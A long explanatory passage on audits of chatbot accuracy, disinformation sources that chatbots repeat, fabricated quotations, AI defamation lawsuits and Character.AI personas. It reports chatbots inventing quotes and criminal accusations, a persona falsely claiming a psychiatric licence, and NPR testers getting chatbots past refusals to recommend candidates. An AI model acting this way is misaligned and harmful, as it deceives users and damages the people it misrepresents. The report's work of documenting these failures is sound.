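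Whether that counts as progress depends on what a user does after a refusal. A user who then goes to a reliable website is better off than one who receives a confident falsehood, but a user who gives up or turns to the social media post that prompted the question may not be.

Missing answers caused similar confusion over the Post's voter guides. The chatbots didn't name a congressional district in 48% of the guides, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. About 11% of all guides therefore named the wrong district (0.52 × 0.22), and about 41% named the right one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48% as the rate at which chatbots got basic information wrong. A guide without a district is not much use, but a wrong district can lead voters to study candidates they can't vote for.

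The missing districts also make the ranking of the chatbots misleading. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one at all. Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

Refusals vary by language too. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*) found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. Those rates include refusals, so they don't mean that more than half of the answers were false.

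### Single claims and whole answers

A low error rate per claim can produce a high error rate per answer, because each answer contains many claims. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims, or about 13 each, and found that 11% lacked clear support in the cited pages. If unsupported claims were spread at random, the share of Overviews with at least one would be:

share of answers affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

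Here p is the error rate per claim and n is the number of claims in an answer. With p at 0.11 and n at 13, about 78% of answers would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in the worst answers, which would lower that share. Even so, an error rate of one claim in nine is compatible with the broadcasters' finding that 81% of answers had at least a minor issue.

Most of the unsupported claims were not shown to be false. For 7.0% of all claims, the cited pages didn't address the point. For example, one Overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS, while its sources named other sellers. For another 1.4%, the sources conflicted with each other. Only 2.7% of claims contradicted a source. One Overview, for instance, said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its sources described a single loop around it. At that rate, the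 formula implies that about 30% of Overviews contain at least one contradicted claim.

Google has said that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". The 2.7% figure is consistent with a fairly low rate of plain misreporting, but even a low rate produces many errors across billions of searches. A language model checked the claims, and human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they examined. The software that split the Overviews into claims missed about a sixth of the facts in a sample, so the 11% figure covers only the claims it found.

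Judging answers on several criteria at once also raises the share that count as failures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI, which judged that four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error.

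The broadcasters' 45% is a combined figure of this kind, and it would have been about 34% without Gemini. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three chatbots ranged from 30% to 37%. The 20% figure for accuracy is a more useful measure of how often the facts are wrong, although it also includes altered quotations.

Auditors can also count omissions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, examines 2,400 answers from six models about elections in ten states. A week later, Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that a new study, apparently this one, found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That is more than twice Gardner's 13.9%, but an incomplete answer, such as one that omits an identification rule, may not state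 anything false.

### The choice of questions

The broadcasters' results varied widely by question, even though the chatbots and the scoring stayed the same. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Chatbots did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and subjects where they had to separate fact from opinion. A test with more questions like the World Cup one would have produced a much lower average rate of significant issues.

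Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's material, such as "Use DW sources where possible", which few people would type. The instruction may have increased sourcing errors by sending the chatbot to look for an article that didn't exist or that it couldn't open. The journalists who rated the answers worked for the same broadcasters, which want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. They knew their own work well enough to spot distortions of it, but a second, independent set of ratings would have made the results more convincing.

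Chatbots made more errors on voting procedures than on election questions in general. Gardner reports a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all subjects, or 10.9% when misleading claims are included. The average on voting procedures was 13.9%, but the error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers on voting procedures were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

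NewsGuard's results depend on which falsehoods are circulating. Of the 330 answers it collected from 11 chatbots in June 2025, 28% repeated a false claim. The rate was 20% in *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and 35% in August, when NewsGuard tested ten chatbots. The models can't have improved and then deteriorated that much in two months. *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes the high June figure to a rush of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran.

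Scores for individual chatbots are even less stable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% between the two August audits. If each chatbot received 30 prompts, as in June, Gemini's false answers rose from two to five.

### What the companies object to

Critics most often complain that auditors provoke the errors they report. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that its leading and malign prompts are "a feature, not a bug". It argues that a fair test should include both kinds because some people ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use them to write false stories. This is a good reason to use such prompts, but not to combine them with neutral questions in a single rate. A propagandist who gets the false article he requested hasn't been misled,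 so anyone who wants to know the risk to an ordinary user needs a separate rate for neutral questions.

OpenAI made a similar objection to a separate test that NPR ran during the midterm campaign. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the test and the companies' responses. NPR's testers posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first. The testers sent two or three prompts, sometimes saying that the voter was in a hurry, and every chatbot except Gemini then gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates to consider.

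OpenAI said the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic said its two lists only responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one September week. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, replied that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". Anthropic's figure measures how often people ask for voting advice, while NPR tested what happens when they do, and it is not unusual for a user to be in a hurry.

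Anthropic also objected that Dewey Square Group had collected part of its data through an API, where some of the Claude app's safeguards may not be active. Innovating for the Public Good said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. That was the right check, but it was internal, and publishing the paired answers would let others judge it. App and API answers can differ substantially. For example, the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to name a candidate, but their API versions named one.

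Companies sometimes respond to an audit by changing the product. Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after the Post contacted it, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT handled requests for voter guides. None of the ten companies in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit replied to its request for comment, according to Axios.

Chatbot audits are hard to repeat. NewsGuard says later attempts will often give different results because new fact-checks appear, companies update their models, and answers vary with a user's location and subscription. On request, it offers other researchers newer false claims and prompts, which help them test whether chatbots still give false answers. But to check a past score, they would need the original prompts, answers and ratings.

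### Which trends the figures support

Chatbots became more willing to answer questions about the news between 2024 and 2025. NewsGuard recorded a fall in refusals from 31% to none, and the EBU reports a fall from 3% in the BBC's first study to 0.5% in their joint study. The agreement is more persuasive because the two groups used quite different questions. The trend doesn't extend to every subject, since chatbots still often declined to name a voter's district in 2026.

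Some evidence also suggests that answers to ordinary questions improved. Significant issues affected 51% of answers about BBC content in the first study and 37% in the second, though the researchers adapted their method between the two, which may explain part of the drop. *AI and Elections*, by States United, an organisation that works on American election rules, examined nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026. It reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI became more accurate on common voting questions, but directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

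The evidence on deliberate falsehoods is weaker. NewsGuard's rate rose from 18% to 35% and then fell to about 28%, but it also moved by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025. With that much variation, three results can't establish a trend. NPR's finding in August 2026 that chatbots debunked about three-quarters of foreign propaganda stories is encouraging, but NPR used different claims and a different scoring system, so its result can't be added to NewsGuard's series.

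Auditors could measure change better by asking successive models the same neutral questions and adding new ones each time to catch companies that had fixed only the answers to the old ones. They would also report refusals separately and ask each question several times.

### Why audits rarely identify the cause

Most audits record only that an answer was wrong, not whether its source was false, misreported or missing, so developers can't tell from an error rate what to fix. NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers partly to live search, but the chatbots it tested gained search in the same year that they stopped refusing to answer. Its figures can't separate the effects of these two changes. Asking each chatbot the same questions with search on and off would show the effect of search alone.

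The Post traced some errors to their sources. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it had copied the mistake from myvotega.com, a largely AI-written site run by one man. He was surprised that ChatGPT had cited his site, and he corrected the page. Training ChatGPT to read more carefully would not have prevented this error, but choosing a better source would have.

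The EBU's reviewers found several errors in Gemini's answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini treated a satirical segment from Radio France as serious evidence, changed the words of a quotation and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Radio France had published nothing that needed correcting. Examples like this show one cause of failure, but the broadcasters didn't say how many of the answers that failed their review had the same cause.

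Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own fact-checks. Some chatbots began answering correctly within days, which suggests that they had lacked a reliable source. Others still gave misinformation after the fact-check was online, so the lack of a source can't fully explain their errors. The search may have failed to find the fact-check, or the model may not have used it.

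Xu and colleagues label claims that contradict a source separately from claims that have no source, but their labels don't show whether an accurately summarized page was itself true. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes a similar gap in its fact-checking study. The chatbots cited mostly credible outlets that leaned left overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, their search systems or the supply of published material was responsible. To separate these causes, auditors would have to save every page a chatbot retrieved, including those it didn't cite, and check whether each page was true and whether the answer reported it correctly. Developers already have those records, but outside auditors usually see only the finished answer and its links.

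## Fake outlets, experts and documents that chatbots treat as real

People deciding whether to believe a page often look first at who published it. A newspaper's name or a university address is a useful shortcut because nobody can investigate every claim. Impersonators exploit this by attaching a trusted name to something its owner never produced. A chatbot that summarises the page may repeat the name along with the claim, so the user reads "according to Le Point" without seeing the odd web address or clumsy captions that might have raised doubts.

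A borrowed identity can help a false page in two ways. First, a search engine may rank the page higher because it sits on an established site. Second, the model writes its answer from the page's text, and a document with an abstract, a methods section and references looks like the genuine research papers in its training data. There is better evidence for the first effect. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, planted pages on an established site appeared in answers about twice as often as pages on new sites that Google had indexed. The best-known demonstration of the second effect, a hoax about an eye disease, is less conclusive than it first appears.

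### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen use. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not been peer-reviewed.

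In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she invented a university and a researcher because universities rank highly as sources and people trust a researcher more than a company. She also put the disease's name in several places to make it look credible, but didn't run a mass campaign.

Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser", supposedly worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent city. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up and that its 50 participants did not exist. The authors thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation among their funders.

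By April 2024, chatbots were treating bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini said excessive exposure to blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up the fake disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

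Some scientists were fooled too. A peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition affecting the skin around the eyes. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, since they could now draw on a journal as well as a preprint. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the article. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and the hoax now has a Wikipedia page, so anyone who asks the same questions today is testing chatbots under quite different conditions.

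The experiment shows that chatbots can pass on a claim even when its source contains an open admission that it was invented. It can't show that the scholarly format was the reason, because chatbots also picked up the blog posts, and the team didn't publish a matching disease on blogs alone. Bixonimania was also a data void, so at first a chatbot that searched for the name could find little except the team's own pages. Slocum and colleagues' training experiments give some reason to doubt that format matters much, since famous names did little to make models learn a false claim. A better test would present similar invented diseases as preprints, blog posts and forum comments on sites that are equally easy to find.

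It is also unclear whether the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training or found it through live search. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how text gets from Common Crawl into a language model, but she also notes that chatbots take in current information from the internet. The answers appeared within a few months of the first posts, which is fast if the chatbots had to be pretrained again first. Live search more likely explains at least some of the answers, especially Copilot's, because Microsoft had built Copilot into its Bing search engine. Live search might also explain why the confession had no effect, since the model may have received only the passages that described the disease.

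Asking the same models with search turned off would have distinguished between the two explanations. This matters because taking the papers down can correct only the answers that rely on search.

### The report that Le Point never published

Propagandists often use the name of a real institution, whereas the bixonimania team invented its own. On 10 April 2026, pro-Russian Telegram channels with a combined audience of more than 550,000 spread a story that over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers sent to France for treatment had deserted and were living there illegally. They credited the story to the French magazine Le Point, and some attached a video with its logo. Russian and Belarusian outlets, including Izvestia and a site in the Pravda network, then repeated it.

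Gwara Media's *Debunking Russian fakes. No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn't desert* (2026) describes how the video's makers copied Le Point's style, putting the magazine's logo in the upper right corner and ending with an animated "Le Point" title and two names as video credits. But the captions were in English, while the magazine's own videos have French captions. The hospital in the video was in Latvia. The clip of the French politician Nathalie Arthaud supposedly warning about the deserters came from a video in which she criticised Donald Trump's policy towards Iran. Gwara's fact-checkers searched Le Point's website and four of its social media accounts and found no such investigation.

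The video's numbers were also impossible. It claimed that one in three Ukrainian servicemen treated in France in 2025 had stayed there, which would mean about 60,000 patients that year. Ukraine's health ministry told Gwara Media that France had treated 239 Ukrainians in four years and that the programme had sent 6,653 abroad in total.

A few days after that fact-check appeared, NewsGuard asked the free version of Claude about the story. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude described the fake Le Point report as real in two of three answers, one to a leading question and one to a request written from a propagandist's point of view. Its source both times was France.News-Pravda.com, which poses as a news site. Claude apparently never searched Le Point's own website.

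Meta AI made the same mistake in NPR's July test, almost three months after the fact-check. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it said it had found no confirmation of the figure from the French or Ukrainian government. This caveat cast doubt on the accuracy of Le Point's report but still implied that Le Point had published one. A reader could reasonably conclude that a respected magazine had an exclusive story.

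In the Claude audit, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in five of 30 answers, and at least three of those five attributed the claim to an organisation that had never made it. Two of these were the answers about Le Point. In another, Claude wrongly confirmed that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month as they tried to cross the river Tisza into Hungary to avoid the draft. The claim came from Matryoshka, a Russian operation that specialises in imitating credible sources. Ukrainian officials put the number of deaths at 70 across all the country's borders in four years.

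Claude's citations made this answer look better supported than it was. One led to another Pravda site. The other led to a 2024 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which discussed drownings in the Tisza but gave a total of 45 rather than the number in the answer. The article also made a separate false claim about Ukrainian military deaths.

Marchl and colleagues present the audit as showing a sharp decline, but it includes too few answers to establish a trend. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers (15%) to typical users' questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. Over the previous year, it had cited such media in 4% of comparable answers. NPR found that state-aligned sources were more common in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. Bad sources may have caused those failures, but a story with few good sources is also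 harder to debunk.

Publicity about impersonators may raise their search rankings. Marc Faddoul, who directs the research group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that coverage of the Pravda network could have this effect. Search engines have long treated links to a site as a sign of its importance, even if the linking article is a warning. Fact-checkers can limit the effect by naming a fake site without linking to it.

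The makers of these videos have repeatedly misused Le Point's name. *FIP: Le Point logo used in false Armenia report* (2026) describes a February video that used the magazine's logo to claim that 70% of the members of Armenia's ruling party had applied for French citizenship. In June, another video using Le Point's name claimed that the BBC had found 70,000 French mercenaries fighting in Ukraine. The BBC and the French armed forces ministry denied the story to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, found nothing to connect the mercenaries video with a Le Point journalist called Hansel, who writes about health and nutrition. The name Hansel also appears in the April video's credits.

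### From fake local newspapers to stolen bylines

Le Point can deny a story that appears in an imitation of the magazine. A made-up local newspaper avoids this problem, since few people outside a town know what its papers are called. John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow, built a network of such sites. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) found that leading chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites in a third of their responses and cited the sites as authoritative sources. NewsGuard, which ran the test, asked only about stories that the sites had already spread, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

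The method has outlasted those models. NewsGuard later identified 139 fake French news sites with ties to the Kremlin. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, reported that Dougan's sites belong to a larger Russian operation known as Storm-1516. NewsGuard (2026) found that the operation published 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, compared with 12 in 2024. In the United States, somebody has also used fake news sites to promote candidates for Congress, and ChatGPT cited one of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon.

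Impersonators also use real people's names. In March 2025, a YouTube video appeared to show Réaulf Fleming, described as a Caribbean AIDS activist, saying that his late brother had had sex with President Emmanuel Macron. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* reports that Fleming and his brother are real people who had met Macron, but the statement was false. When NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether Fleming had said this, five repeated the claim as fact. The true details probably helped the claim seem credible, because a search for Fleming's name could confirm that he existed.

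Journalists are useful targets for the same reason. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* describes a website that put the names of five real journalists on its articles. A chatbot that checked the names would have found that they belonged to real journalists. One of the site's articles suggested foul play in the death of a surgeon who supposedly had proof that Brigitte Macron was transgender. Armêl Balogog of the French broadcaster franceinfo, who investigated the site, compared it with pro-Russian operations that impersonate news outlets, except that this site impersonated individuals.

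### Invented journalists and research institutes

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two campaigns that used invented people and institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines" and the Russian one "Dark Clark".

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered their articles to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors.

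Real publications gave these invented journalists credibility that a new website would have lacked. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the publications, the American site Daily Kos and the British-based Middle East Monitor. The Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and later took down their author pages. At Daily Kos, the persona posted in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts before publication. A search system that rates websites as a whole could give such a post the same standing as a staff report.

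The Russian operators set up a research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They ran it through a made-up identity and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Most of the centre's publications were original research by these employees. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some claims from this material spread widely enough to draw official denials.

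In one case, impersonation led to a real event. The operators reported to their superiors that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done, so their account may be unreliable. If it is right, a chatbot that looked up the school event would have found an accurate report with no sign of who had arranged it.

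Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described an operation that relied on copying instead. The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community in Israel and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Its website listed famous thinkers such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, as well as at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of the three had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

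OpenAI examined 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. A paper on migration governance appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. Kate Hooper co-wrote the original, which may explain the mix-up. Most of the text was genuine scholarship, so a chatbot that judged the institute by the quality of its articles could well have rated it highly.

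None of this shows that the campaigns changed what chatbots tell people. OpenAI judged their reach mainly by views, followers, republication and public reactions, and neither NPR nor Antoniuk reports a test of chatbot answers. The Iranian articles seem the most likely to have influenced those answers, because they appeared on established sites. The sovereignty index might also appear in answers about which countries are the most sovereign, since few other organisations publish such a ranking. Researchers could test for this influence by asking chatbots about claims that appear only in the campaigns' material and checking whether the answers cite it.

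### Which checks would have exposed them

| Case | False identity | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania | Invented author and university | Look up the university, or read the methods section |
| Deserters in France | Le Point | Search the magazine's own site and accounts |
| Deaths in the Tisza | Human Rights Watch | Search the organisation's own reports |
| Fleming video | A real activist | Ask Fleming, or find a reporter who has |
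| International Burke Institute | Real academics | Search for a sentence from an article, or check the expert's university page |
| Iranian articles | Invented freelance journalists | Look for a career before the first article, and check where the accounts are based |
| Social Research Center | Invented institute with real employees | Find out who controls and pays for it |

The easiest of these checks is to go back to the supposed source. Before a chatbot writes that Le Point or Human Rights Watch reported something, it could search that organization's site. This takes one extra search, but many publishers block chatbots. A chatbot that can't check should attribute the claim to the page it read, for instance "according to a Pravda site, Le Point reported this", so the user can at least see where the claim came from.

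A fraudster can publish pages that pair an airline's name with the fraudster's own phone number, and a chatbot asked for the airline's helpline could repeat that number. Callers would then reach someone who claims to work for the airline and asks for card details. A false number can be more dangerous than a false news story because the user acts on it at once and has no reason to compare sources. A chatbot could avoid the problem by giving only numbers from the company's own website, and users can check there before they call.

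Checking that an author exists is less effective when impersonators use real people's names. Kate Howell and the five French journalists are real, so a chatbot has to confirm that they wrote the articles attributed to them. Searching for almost any sentence from the Burke Institute's articles would have led to the original paper. An attentive reader might also have noticed that one article called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

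An invented freelancer can't be checked against a real person. One of the Iranian personas, Ervin B. Hoskins, described himself as an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's account information placed his account in Iran, while X's showed that his account there was connected through an Android app for West Asia. An editor could have found this in a few minutes or asked for a video call. A chatbot that fetches a finished article is unlikely to look up its author's Instagram account, and a more careful operator could have hidden the location.

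The Social Research Center would have passed almost every check in the table. Its employees were real, its research was mostly original, and even its staff apparently didn't know who was in charge. The operators revealed themselves by using ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which OpenAI could read but outside researchers could not.

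## How AI systems pose as real people and institutions

Someone put Le Point's name on the story about Ukrainian deserters before any chatbot repeated it. A chatbot can also invent a statement and attribute it to a real person or institution, without any false page to copy. It can answer as if it were a celebrity or a doctor, or write for social media accounts that pass as human. Related software can copy a person's voice and face.

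### Quotations that nobody said

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact. In the broadcasters' 2025 test, 1,053 answers contained a direct quotation, and the EBU reports that 12% of these had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. These percentages imply about 126 faulty answers, nearly half of them from Gemini. That is about 5% of all 2,709 rated answers.

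A model predicts quotations the same way it predicts any other text, so it can replace a speaker's actual words with a likely paraphrase. When Birmingham's refuse collectors went on strike, the BBC quoted the union leader Sharon Graham on "savage pay cuts". Perplexity cited that article but, under the heading "Key Quotes", quoted her as complaining of "drastic pay reductions". Two more quotations in the same answer, attributed to her union and the city council, appeared in none of the cited pages.

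Chatbots can also present other people's summaries as direct quotations. ChatGPT quoted the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". His words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the mistake probably came from these reports.

Some alterations change the meaning of a quotation. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation" for Turkey. Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet", which turns a statement of principle into a verdict on Turkey, and it didn't attribute the statement to the Parliament. In another case, ChatGPT accurately quoted a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair" but attributed it to President Zelensky, although the page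 it cited named the minister.

Developers could catch many of these errors with a simple software check. Before the answer appears, the software could search the cited page for the exact words and remove the quotation marks if it found no match. This wouldn't have helped with the minerals deal, because the words were on the page. It would also wrongly flag accurate translations.

Some of these mistakes can also damage trust in news organisations. In separate BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors.

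### Invented accusations in court

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him that year. According to those statements, women had accused him of sexual assault, a nonexistent ex-wife had accused him of stalking, and he had shot a man in the leg. He also alleges that the tools made up their sources (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

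On 24 July 2026, Adams, a Delaware judge, refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge has to accept the facts in the complaint and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the decision was not a finding that Google had defamed anyone.

Starbuck must first show that somebody else received the statements. His complaint relies partly on a Google chatbot's output, which stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, on his account, routinely misrepresented the truth about him. The objection is a good one, since chatbots readily produce exact figures without records to support them. Adams held only that the number might be right. Two people who approached Starbuck in person about what they had read could be much better witnesses, if his lawyers can identify them.

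The harder requirement to meet is "actual malice". Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, so he must prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The test concerns a person's state of mind, but a language model can invent a criminal record without any employee knowing.

One of Starbuck's two ways around this problem is another chatbot admission, this time of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory, which has the same weakness as the user count. Adams called the theory sensational but allowed it to proceed.

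Starbuck had also warned Google. In December 2023, he complained publicly that Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, was spreading falsehoods about him, including, according to Claims Journal (2026), a link to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. He also wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. If the letters identified the same accusations and Google's staff ignored them, he would have an ordinary argument about what Google knew. But the court has not seen the letters, and a developer warned about one invented crime can't predict from that warning which crime the model will generate next.

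OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence. The evidence showed that ChatGPT had warned users about errors, and the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Google relied on this ruling, but Adams replied that she had no such evidence before her, including evidence of which warnings Google's users had seen.

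A private company may find it easier to sue for defamation than a public figure would, because American law generally requires only public figures to prove actual malice. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts.

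German courts have moved faster, partly because a plaintiff seeking an order to stop a false statement doesn't have to prove malice. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop AI Overviews from describing a publishing house as a subscription scam. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law usually makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court instead held Google responsible for the Overview as its own text, because an Overview composes a new account, including assertions found in none of the cited pages.

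The court also rejected the argument that users should have checked the answer themselves. Under the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google told reporters that the decision wasn't final, and the magazine Security Management reports that the company will appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the wider question first, in an appeal from a related ruling in Hamm.

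### How a chatbot comes to claim a medical licence

A persona works like a short system prompt that describes a character, and the model produces text that the character would be likely to say. A psychiatrist in a story who is asked whether she is licensed will probably say yes, so that is also the model's most likely reply. If the user asks for the licence number, the model generates something that looks like one. The software does not have to check a medical register for either answer.

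The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched for "psychiatry" on Character.AI, a platform where users have created more than 18 million characters for others to talk to. The investigator chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It said it had studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a number that was not a valid medical licence there. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April. That figure doesn't show how many people took the character for a doctor, and many may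 have known they were playing a game.

Character.AI has displayed notices in its chats that characters are not real people, with extra warnings on those presented as doctors or therapists. But the character may contradict the notice. A user who doubts the warning will naturally ask the character, and the instruction to play a persona makes a false answer more likely. A developer could train the model to drop the role whenever someone asks about its qualifications, though this would interrupt people who want the fiction.

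Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 and is seeking an immediate order to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The state is suing under a law against practising medicine without a licence, which doesn't require it to show that a patient was hurt. The company could argue that a fictional character can't practise medicine, and the court would then have to decide whether a chatbot's offer to assess a real person's depression is still fiction.

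Character.AI may soon have a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company has chosen a winning bidder, subject to a court hearing in December. Forty state attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company adopted its limits on children's access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse them.

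### Chatbots with real people's names

The same kind of instruction can name a real person. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) found dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of celebrities, including Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two labelled as Taylor Swift "parody" bots.

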